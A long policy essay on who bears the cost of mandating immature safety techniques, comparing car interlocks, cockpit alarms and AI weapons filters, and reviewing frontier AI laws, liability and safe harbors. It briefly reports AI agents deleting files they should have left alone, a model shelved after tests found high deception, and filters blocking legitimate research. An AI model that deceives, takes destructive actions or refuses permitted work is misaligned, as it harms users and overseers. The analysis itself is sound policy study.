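In 1970 Ford suggested a cheaper alternative to air bags, an interlock that would stop a car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. From August 1973 NHTSA let carmakers use it in place of passive restraints, and most did. The device cost little, and car buyers presumably paid for it.

No carmaker had sold seat-belt interlocks widely before the rule, so nobody had found their faults at a smaller scale. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one earlier study that the regulator had funded, and it used rental cars. Drivers with the interlock wore their belts on 56% of trips, compared with about 50% for those with a warning buzzer, but the difference was not statistically significant. A third of each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

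The interlock increased belt use. Observers in several cities found that 59% of drivers of 1974 models wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 models with only a buzzer and light. A survey of 19 cities found a rate of 67% for the 1974 models. But the rate fell as owners disconnected the device or found ways around it. The interlock also stopped people from moving a car a few feet without a belt, and a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could prevent the car from starting.

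Many owners complained to Congress, which banned the interlock requirement in October 1974, 14 months after it took effect. The new law also limited warning buzzers to eight seconds and gave Congress a veto over future rules on air bags. A later test found that the eight-second reminder had almost no effect: 13.1% of drivers wore belts with it and 12.8% without it. The earlier wording of the U.S. Code shows that the restrictions on interlocks and buzzers lasted until 2012, so the failed mandate kept the government from requiring a better reminder for nearly 40 years.

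### The alarm that pilots put up with

On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft was working properly, but the crew had descended too early. Later that month, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave American airlines about a year to install ground-proximity warning systems in their large aircraft.

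The engineer Donald Bateman developed the ground proximity warning system in the late 1960s, and a few airlines installed it voluntarily. It measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and sounded an alarm if the gap was closing too quickly, so it couldn't detect a mountain ahead, and it often went off during normal approaches over hilly ground. The early airlines paid for the equipment and dealt with the worst of the false alarms. Once the system became compulsory, every airline had to pay for it, but the government still set fares with the industry's costs in mind, so passengers probably bore much of the expense.

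False alarms could be dangerous because they taught crews to distrust the device. In 1978 a flight engineer switched off the alarm as his plane approached Pensacola, Florida. The plane came down in the bay moments later, and three passengers drowned. But manufacturers kept adjusting the system, and in the 1990s they added satellite positioning and a digital map of the terrain so it could warn of mountains ahead. The FAA required the improved version in the early 2000s.

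Large American airliners flew into the ground much less often after the 1974 rule. Air traffic controllers got a similar alarm within a few years, so the cockpit equipment doesn't explain the whole drop.

Both devices annoyed their users, but a pilot could keep flying through a false alarm, while a faulty interlock kept the driver from driving away. Pilots were also trained professionals whose lives depended on not flying into the ground. Airlines owned the warning equipment and could report its faults to the manufacturer, whereas the interlocks belonged to millions of voters.

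A weapons filter that blocks harmless questions is more like the interlock. A government could require labs to run the filter without letting it block anything for the first six months, and make blocking compulsory only once false positives are below a stated limit. A monitor that alerts a lab's security staff to suspicious behavior by an AI agent is more like the cockpit alarm, so a government could reasonably require it earlier, while it still makes frequent mistakes.

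### Choices for the rule-maker

A rule that names a device can lock in an early design. The passive-restraint rule required a result instead, but it allowed detachable belts that owners might never use. Abeles argues that requiring air bags from the start would have made them cheaper sooner. That is probably right, but the requirement would also have put millions of the early, dangerous bags on the road at a time when children often rode in front. Requiring a result is usually better, as it is in a voluntary agreement, but the regulator has to measure that result in real use. The rule also needs to limit the harm the technique itself can do. For a weapons filter, that harm includes refusing harmless questions from biologists and chemists.

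Phasing in air bags by percentage of cars worked well because each equipped car protected its own occupants, and companies could start with the models that were easiest to change. This approach would work badly for a weapons filter, because if a lab filtered 90% of its traffic, attackers would look for the other 10%. The filter should instead cover all of a model's traffic from a set date, with the earliest dates for the most capable models.

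The FAA phased in its alarm requirement by aircraft size, starting with large airliners, then adding small jets with at least ten passenger seats in 1978 and turboprops of that size in the 1990s. This gave small operators time to benefit from the large airlines' experience. A small AI company would gain even more from a delay, since debugging a filter could cost it many times as much as running one. But a small company can release a dangerous model, so any exemption should depend on what the model can do as well as on the company's size.

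Regulators should charge for extensions, because the railways that asked for more time kept their money for up to two and a half years longer than those that met the original deadline. The charge could equal what a late lab saves by not complying. If a filter costs $100 million a year to run, a six-month extension would cost the lab $50 million, which could pay for shared debugging.

A law that makes an AI safety technique compulsory should let the regulator change the test and the thresholds. NHTSA could fix the air-bag test without abandoning air bags, while Congress ended the interlock requirement altogether. The law should also require a public review within a year, because models change much faster than cars. Reviewers should have the power to suspend a technique that is doing more harm than good.

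**Whether to reimburse early adopters.** A deadline that companies believe in already rewards going first, because it ends the period in which rivals can take the first adopter's customers. In the two-lab game with $250 million in revenue at stake, a lab that adopts alone loses $250 million in the first year. If a mandate makes its rival adopt in the second year, the first lab earns $200 million that year and ends up $50 million behind. A reimbursement slightly above $50 million would then be enough to persuade it to go first.

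If there is an even chance the government will cancel the mandate, the lab loses $150 million on average, assuming it drops the technique after a cancellation. The government then has to offer three times as much. After the reversals over air bags, a carmaker would have had good reason to ask for the larger sum.

The air-bag credit and the railways' right to refuse cars both rewarded early adopters without public spending, so reimbursement doesn't have to be cash. For AI, a regulator could accept a lab's published trial results in place of some of the tests later adopters must pass. A lab shouldn't get money for a technique that would have been profitable anyway, or for a trial whose faults it keeps secret.

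### What AI regulators can't count

Safety devices for railways, cars and aircraft were meant to prevent accidents that were frequent enough to count. Coupling railway cars injured more than 8,000 trainmen in 1893, so a real improvement showed up within a few years. A biological attack aided by an AI model might never happen, with or without a filter. Suppose a filter cut the rate from one attack every 20 years to one every 40. The expected number over a century would fall from five to two and a half, and chance could easily hide the difference.

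A regulator therefore has to rely on substitutes for accident data, such as how often hired testers get past a filter. Substitutes can mislead even when accident data exist, as the crash test with the average-sized dummy did. They are even less reliable for AI because attackers study a filter and adapt to it, unlike the terrain that an aircraft's ground alarm detects. A regulator should keep some of its test attacks secret, replace them often and pay outsiders to find new ones.

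Other AI harms are easier to count. Labs and their customers can record how often an agent deletes files it should have left alone, or how often a filter blocks legitimate work. Rules on these failures could develop much as those on brakes and air bags did, with the regulator raising the standard as results accumulate.

Some mandates to prevent rare disasters may be justified even without accident data. If a filter costs about 1% of a lab's computing bill and a successful attack could kill thousands, even a small reduction in risk may be worth the money. But the lack of data is a reason to require cheap techniques before expensive ones, and to be more cautious about a rule that would stop useful models from reaching the public.

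### When a mandate is going wrong

Companies' compliance plans can show that a rule is badly written before it takes effect. NHTSA learned from the carmakers' plans that nearly all of them would choose automatic belts. An AI regulator should ask each lab a year ahead how it plans to comply, and rewrite the rule if most choose a filter that satisfies the wording but stops few attacks.

After the deadline, regulators can best judge the rule by how users behave. Drivers who disconnected their interlocks found the device more trouble than it seemed to be worth. The equivalent for AI would be biologists leaving the filtered services for models that anyone can download and run without a filter. The regulator would then need to reduce false positives quickly, because a rule that drives away legitimate users loses political support and protects less.

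A regulator should also look separately at the groups its tests leave out. Air bags had a good average record even while they were killing children, and only a count by age and seat showed how serious the problem was.

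## What laws now require of AI developers, and who bears the cost

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a specific safety technique, whereas Congress told the railways which devices to fit. Three American states require labs to publish a safety plan and follow it, and Illinois will add an outside audit in 2028. The European Union goes further by requiring the safeguards to be adequate, but it lets each lab choose them.

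| Law | Main demands | Applies from | Who pays for outside checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plan, a report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 | No audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours, plus registration | January 2027 | No audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
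| Illinois's SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | January 2027, but January 2028 for the plan and audit | The lab | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Safety plan, testing, adequate safeguards and usually outside evaluation | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The lab | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Plans that labs write for themselves

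The main duties in the three state laws apply to the same companies, as a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. They must explain how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what they will do about the risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

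These are mainly disclosure laws, because the lab sets its own danger thresholds and picks its own safeguards. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by barring a lab from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor got that clause removed in negotiations.

Still, a lab has to keep to what it publishes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the state fine a large lab that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If the framework promises a weapons filter on all traffic, the lab can't switch the filter off without changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

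A lab that promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework has very little to violate. The laws therefore create more legal risk for a first adopter that commits to a specific technique than for a rival that stays vague. Legislators could correct this by requiring every large lab to list the safeguards it runs and the share of test attacks each one stops.

The fines are also small, though a lab might fear the publicity more than the fine. The imaginary lab with a $10 billion inference bill pays $100 million a year for the cheap filter, so a $1 million fine equals less than four days of that cost. In the two-lab game, only a penalty of more than $150 million changed a lab's decision.

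### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit it requires as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The lab hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the lab has followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The lab must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

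The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model or decide whether the safeguards are good enough, so a lab could pass the audit by following a weak plan.

SB 315 does make one immature technique compulsory, the auditing of frontier labs. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no standard audit of AI safety exists yet. Daniel Didech, a sponsor of the bill, argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors. Accountants may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

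The legislature moved the audit's start from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors time to learn. Labs that already have embedded evaluators are doing some of the work of debugging a practice that their rivals will have to adopt in 2028.

SB 315 bans payment for a favorable result, but a lab can still look for a lenient auditor, as Gujarat's factories could. Each large developer also pays a "pro rata share" of the state's cost of administering the law, though the law doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on size.

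There are few public estimates of the total cost of compliance. Latham & Watkins judges that a lab already prepared for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending for more than a year. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has no obvious reason to understate the work. The audit is the main addition. An audit by 20 specialists working for a year would cost $20 million at the salaries assumed earlier, but one that tests no models should be cheaper. At $5 million, it would cost 0.025% of revenue for a lab that earns $20 billion, and 1% for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

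### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The Act describes these duties only broadly, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice with the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

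That chapter requires safeguards that are appropriate to the risk and robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. Its examples include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, staged release, and newer methods such as making a model's written reasoning transparent. A lab doesn't have to use any of them, but it must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model. A lab whose model could really help someone make a biological weapon would struggle to justify that conclusion without a filter or something equally good. Of the rules now in force, this one comes closest to compelling a lab to adopt an immature technique.

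The code also requires model testing that is at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. If a lab can show that a different method is at least as safe and more efficient, the code treats it as an advance that others should consider adopting. The code also notes that a precise safeguard, such as one that blocks weapons work without obstructing medical research, takes more effort to build than a crude one.

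Labs must normally hire qualified outside evaluators at their own expense. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Smaller companies can get simpler reporting duties and ask the Commission's AI Office for support, so taxpayers may bear a little of the cost.

For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, six times what the hypothetical lab pays to run its filter for a year. Even a one-in-four chance of that fine would cost the lab $150 million on average, so the penalty is large enough to matter. The EU has been able to impose it only since August 2, 2026.

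### Attempts to override the states

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to stop state AI laws in several ways. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework for legislation, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. None of these is a statute, and only Congress can clearly override the states here. California's law remains in force, and New York's and Illinois's are due to take effect on January 1.

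Lawsuits can affect legislation before anyone wins. Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, support the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced in July, it would also stop states from adding their own substantive duties in those areas. In November Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws and overriding only weaker ones.

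The bill hadn't passed by early December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the president to veto any AI regulation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

One national rule would spare labs from doing similar paperwork several times, and Congress could achieve that without overriding the states. SB 315 already lets a lab meet its requirements, including outside audits, by following a federal rule that Illinois has recognized as equivalent. The duplication is also limited for now, because the three laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard.

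### What Anthropic has proposed

Anthropic supported the state laws and now wants stronger ones. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company favored transparency first because early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can be used.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the company's accompanying framework, which dates from June 2026. The framework would require labs to test their models, secure their weights, publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator review the results. The government could block a dangerous release, and fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic wants governments and industry to ensure evaluators have enough funding. It also proposed a system for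 rating evaluators and assigning them to labs, so that labs can't choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in October, was much weaker on this point. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the findings. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which wouldn't have needed to defer to the department's judgment. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would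 address some of the other problems.

Amodei set out five principles for legislation on November 30:

1. Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model, and the government can block a release or stop internal use.
3. Every frontier lab accepts embedded evaluators.
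4. A lab waits before it uses a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, which is a clear change from the October draft. Mowshowitz quotes the passage on this and agrees with it.

### Spreading costs that some labs already bear

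Some of these principles would make competitors pay for things Anthropic already does. Anthropic has METR evaluators working inside the company, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would cost it little. Most of the new expense would fall on labs that have no such evaluators or give them narrower access.

According to Stanton, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future ones. A required 60-day wait would add 46 days for Anthropic and 60 days for a lab with no waiting period. A required 90-day wait would add 76 and 90 days. Most of the wait Anthropic proposes would therefore be new to Anthropic too.

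During the wait, a lab could still sell the new model, and its researchers could keep using the old one. Suppose a 75-day wait delays the next model by 25 days. At the $50 million a week assumed earlier, the imaginary lab would lose about $180 million if it waited alone. If every lab waited, the loss would be smaller, because customers couldn't leave for a rival's newer model.

Amodei argues for legal requirements because one company that defects can endanger the public even if all the others are careful. Requiring every lab to adopt a technique would also prevent most of the sales losses from going first. But none of the five principles includes a refund, a shared debugging fund or credit for published trials, so a lab that expects the law would still have some reason to let others debug the technique first.

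### Is this regulatory capture?

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is that large labs want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford.

The worry has a sound economic basis. The cost of running a filter grows with a company's traffic, but an audit, a safety plan and a legal team cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A rule that imposes mostly fixed costs like these favors the biggest labs, even if nobody intended it to.

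Anthropic replies that small developers would be exempt. Its framework covers only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test closes a gap in the state laws. California's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold, so a start-up that had raised billions but sold very little could train a dangerous model and still avoid them.

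This largely answers the objection for small start-ups, but not for companies just over the revenue threshold. A company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing for an audit, while one with $501 million pays the full $5 million. A levy on companies above the threshold would be fairer. At 0.05% of revenue, it would collect $250,000 from a company with $500 million in revenue and $10 million from one with $20 billion, which together would pay for both companies' audits.

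One way to judge a lab's motives is by how much its proposal would burden the lab itself. By that standard, the accusation fits compulsory embedded evaluators better than the waiting period. But even the waiting period could favor the leading lab if it also applied to companies catching up to a level the leader had already reached. The law should therefore exempt those companies, or start the waiting period for everyone when the first lab reaches that level.

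Regulatory capture can also mean that an industry gets weak rules for itself, and the October draft is better evidence of this kind. It would have replaced the state laws, left the Commerce Department with no power to set standards for evaluators, and required the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer. Hashim attributes these limits to Anthropic's fear of an administration that had already targeted it. That fear was reasonable, but the limits would have protected every other lab, including careless ones.

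### Developers abroad and models that anyone can download

A state can fine a lab that has offices and customers there, but it has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights online and earns nothing from American users. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, but the EU would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European business.

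Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and people who run one on their own computers can leave out the weapons filter because it is separate software. The developer still has to publish a plan, since SB 315 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. The developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data or decide not to release the weights.

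Cloud companies that host open models for customers could filter their traffic. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would leave states free to regulate businesses that deploy AI, so a state could probably still require hosts to do this. Such a requirement would cover people who rent access to an open model, but not those who own enough hardware to run it themselves.

Labs that obey the rules still lose sales to unregulated foreign rivals. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers through export controls on chips, a ban on using data centers remotely, better security for model weights, and action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American labs would itself slow Chinese ones, partly because the American models they draw on would be less capable. That argument is plausible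 for pacing but much less so for a filter, because a company that copies a filtered model's ordinary abilities has no need to copy the filter.

### Rules that freeze a technique in place

No law now in force names a particular technique, so none commits developers to an early design, as a law requiring Anthropic's first classifiers would have done. But the wording of these laws affects whether a lab wants to be the first to adopt a technique.

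SB 315 requires labs to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". A technique that only one lab uses isn't a consensus practice, so the others can wait without falling short, and by waiting they can keep it from becoming one. The EU's "state of the art" standard has the opposite effect, at least for testing. Once one lab shows that a better test works, its rivals may have to match it, which spreads the cost and reduces what they gain by waiting. But a lab might then not disclose a good but expensive method, for fear that regulators would expect it to use the method on every model. "State of the art" is also vague enough that lawyers could dispute its meaning for years.

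Legislators could avoid both problems by requiring a result, but then someone would have to build a test for it. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's legislative proposal, found that the proposal set out how to override state law in much more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. Policymakers would have to do much of that work, at taxpayers' expense unless the labs paid a levy.

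Definitions also go out of date. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that many bills treat AI as a static technology and may not cover later models. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently. The October draft would have made such errors especially hard to fix, because every correction would have required a new act of Congress.

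## Liability, safe harbors and insurance

Courts can also decide who pays for a safety technique, because victims of an AI accident may sue the developer whether or not a regulator has acted. In the United States, many of these claims would rest on negligence, which requires the victim to show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have and that this caused the harm. Judges and juries often start with what other companies in the industry do, which can make it harder for a lab to defend its use of a new technique.

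### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. The government's radio station at Arlington broadcast forecasts of stronger winds. Four other tugs on the same route took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, and three of their captains later testified that they had heard the weather reports. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had only their captains' own radios, neither of which worked properly. Both tugs sailed on into a gale, and each lost a barge off New Jersey.

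In the Second Circuit case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner argued that neither a statute nor any other duty required it to supply radios. Judge Learned Hand rejected this argument. He found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must decide for themselves what care requires. Because some owners had thought radios necessary, he was willing to call the others "too slack". One lab's decision to adopt a safeguard could likewise become evidence against labs that did not adopt it.

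In the Southern District of New York's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial judge relied on a captain's testimony that 90% of coastal tugs had radios, though many of the sets belonged to the captains. Lawyers often cite the case as if hardly any tugs had radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand also noted that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The case is therefore a good precedent against a lab that ignores a mature filter, but a weaker one against a lab that declines to try an immature one.

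In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand reduced this kind of reasoning to a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a weapons filter lowers the yearly chance of a $20 billion attack from 1% to 0.4%, preventing $120 million in expected harm a year. The imaginary lab with the $10 billion inference bill would be negligent to omit the filter if it cost $100 million a year, but not if it cost $2.37 billion, as the first version would have.

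The legal duty to adopt a technique arises once it is cheap, and the first adopter's debugging helps make it cheap. Negligence law can therefore push late adopters to follow, but it gives little reason to go first. Victims of an attack who sue a company for not adopting the filter would still have to prove that it would have stopped the attack.

### The price of departing from custom

Going first can increase a company's legal risk. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) imagine a doctor who invents a better way to stabilize the heads of car-crash victims. The customary treatment permanently injures 50 of every 1,000 patients, and hers injures 20 at the same cost. But doctors who use the customary treatment may win every lawsuit over those 50 injuries, while doctors who use the new one may have to compensate all 20 of their injured patients.

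Several legal rules add to an innovator's liability risk. Courts tend to presume that a company is negligent if it ignores its industry's safety customs, and the company must then prove otherwise. When an accident is unusual and the company had sole control of whatever caused it, the case can go to a jury even if the victim can't identify a specific careless act. Many state courts also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, so an innovator may be unable to call the witness who understands the invention. Parchomovsky and Stein conclude that reliance on custom taxes innovators and subsidizes companies that copy conventional technology.

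One proposed reform is for courts to stop giving custom a special status and weigh the costs and benefits of each precaution. Another is to keep the protection for custom and extend it to worthwhile innovations. The first would expose labs that stick with a bad standard to liability, whereas the second would only protect labs that depart from it.

*Torts v Technology Accommodating Disruptive Innovation* (2016) disputes that the problem is serious, arguing that American law already makes room for new technology by letting companies avoid potentially ruinous liability for risks nobody could have known about. Parchomovsky and Stein reason from legal doctrine and a hypothetical doctor, so they can't say how many real inventions the law has discouraged. For AI labs, the disagreement depends partly on which risks count as unknowable once somebody has run a test.

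### Two ways for a careful lab to lose

If a lab replaces an established classifier with an experimental probe and an attacker gets past it, the victims' lawyers will ask why the lab dropped a classifier that its rivals still trusted. The lab would be in a better position if it had run both, because it could show that it took every customary precaution and added another. But if the old classifier accounts for 5% of a $10 billion annual inference bill, keeping it for three extra months costs $125 million, which the lab should count as part of the debugging cost.

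Testing for dangers can also increase a lab's liability. Suppose two labs sell agents that occasionally delete customers' files. One tests its agent thoroughly and records that this happens once in 10,000 tasks, while the other never checks. Customers sue both. The first lab has to hand over its report, which proves that it knew about the fault and may persuade a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. The second lab can say it didn't know. A court may still find that it should have tested, but its customers have to work out what a test would have shown.

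OpenAI avoided this problem by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company had released the model after its own tests found high levels of deception, the results would have been valuable evidence for anyone the model harmed.

Once a lab publishes the finding, its rivals can no longer plead ignorance, which makes their legal positions more equal. This effect may be stronger in Europe. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. A victim must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but needn't show negligence. A developer can still defend itself by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but other developers could lose that defense once one lab publishes a test that reveals it.

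Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a program that NASA runs. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and injured passengers can still sue. An AI regulator could similarly waive its fines for a fault that a lab finds, reports promptly and fixes.

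### Four forms of protection

A safe harbor can shield a company from regulators, victims or both. The drug regulator's program in the table isn't strictly a safe harbor, but it addresses the same fear of trying something new.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What the company must do | Who bears the loss if the technique fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SAFETY Act designation | A cap on damages and no punitive damages | Persuade the government that the technology is useful, and keep insurance | The company's insurer up to the cap, then the victims |
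| US SAFETY Act certification | A presumed defense against most claims about the design | Also pass a safety review | Mostly the victims |
| US Emerging Technology Program | Early answers from the drug regulator | Explain the new method before applying for approval | The company, as before |
| EU AI sandbox | No administrative fines | Follow an agreed plan and official guidance in good faith | The company |

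### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would keep companies from selling equipment that could stop terrorists. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security approve such technologies for protection from liability. Under the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), the Secretary considers, among other things, how effective the technology is and whether its makers would probably withhold it without the protection.

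The law applies to claims that arise from an act of terrorism. A company with a designation must carry as much insurance as the government requires, and it never owes more than that amount. The government can't require coverage that the market doesn't offer, or that is so expensive it would unreasonably distort the product's price. If the required policy is $50 million and victims could otherwise have recovered $500 million from the company, they lose $450 million. Courts also subtract from victims' awards whatever they get from their own insurance or public benefits.

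Certification goes further by requiring courts to presume that the company has the legal defense available to government contractors, even if it sold the product to a private customer. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006), the defense blocks claims over a defective design or a failure to warn. Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the company's application. A company that discovers a fault after approval and ignores it could therefore keep the defense.

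The program approved only six technologies in its first 16 months. The department then simplified the process and approved 68 more in the next 14 months. HSToday reports that the total passed 1,000 after 15 years. The department's *Safety Act* (2024) notice estimated 56 hours of paperwork per respondent, and the president of one security company told SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* that certification had taken two years. The same article credits certification with lowering insurance premiums.

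For an immature technique, the most useful part of the law is a temporary designation for technology that still needs testing. The department's *Developmental Testing & Evaluation (DT&E) Designations* explains that the protection normally lasts up to 36 months and covers only acts within that period. Recent recipients include two AI systems that monitor security cameras for threats, but also what the department calls "traditional explosive detection canine teams". The full *Approved Technologies* list includes stadium security programs and guard services. Many of these would surely have existed without the law, so the 1,000 approvals don't show that it brought 1,000 new technologies into use.

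Courts have had few chances to interpret the Act. In October 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 58 people at a concert below and injured more than 850. The hotel's owner, MGM Resorts, had hired a certified security company for the concert. In 2018 MGM sued victims of the attack, asking federal courts to declare that it had no liability under the Act. Smart (2019), in *The Route 91 Harvest Festival Shooting*, objects that many victims blamed MGM for failures at the hotel, where the gunman had stockpiled his weapons, rather than for security at the concert. MGM later settled for $800 million, so no court decided how far the protection reached. An AI safe harbor with equally broad wording could let a lab with a certified weapons filter claim protection for an unrelated security failure.

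The existing Act might protect a lab from liability for the filter itself. It covers information technology designed to prevent terrorism, and a filter against biological weapons arguably qualifies. But victims would probably sue over the model that helped the attacker, and it is unclear whether the protection would extend to the model. The Act also doesn't cover accidents unrelated to terrorism.

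### Early answers from regulators

Drugmakers have long hesitated to change how they make medicines, partly because an unfamiliar process could delay approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started its Emerging Technology Program in 2014 to reduce this risk. A company sends a short description of its new method and can discuss it with a team of reviewers and inspectors before filing an application. The company learns what evidence the FDA will want early enough to change the design.

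In 2016 Janssen became the first company with FDA approval to switch an existing drug from batch production to continuous manufacturing, in which ingredients flow through the equipment without stopping between steps. In a 2022 audit, FDA staff found that drugs made this way were approved a median of three months sooner than comparable batch-made drugs, though only a few products had used the method. The company still pays for development, and patients can still sue.

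A similar program would suit a lab that wants to replace its classifier with a cheaper design. The EU's AI Office, for example, could say in advance what evidence would show that the new classifier satisfies the Code of Practice. Shortening the delay by even three months could be worth far more to a lab than protection from an unlikely lawsuit.

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision for a limited time. If a company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't impose an administrative fine on it for breaking the Act. But it remains liable for any damage its experiment does to other people. The authority can stop the experiment if the risks are too serious. At the end, the company gets a report it can use as evidence of compliance.

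This division is sensible because the regulator gives up only its own penalties. Sandboxes offer less to frontier labs, though, because national authorities run them mainly for companies that build AI applications, while the AI Office supervises the largest models.

### Charging those who wait

The American payment-card networks took the opposite approach. In the early 2010s, most American cards still stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a blank card. Chips are much harder to copy, but banks had little reason to issue chip cards that shops couldn't read, and shops had little reason to buy terminals for cards few customers carried.

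When someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, the bank that had issued the real card normally bore the loss. From October 2015, the card networks moved that loss to whichever side, the bank or the shop, had not adopted the chip.

| | Shop's terminal reads chips | Shop's terminal doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Card has a chip** | Bank pays | Shop's side pays |
| **Card has no chip** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

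Banks therefore had a reason to issue chip cards, which let them pass some of the losses to shops, and shops had a reason to upgrade once their customers had the cards. The networks created these incentives through their contracts, without a new law or subsidy.

Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million in 2019. Among merchants that had upgraded, counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than just before the deadline. But much of the fraud moved to online and other remote payments, where the chip made no difference. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so the total increased.

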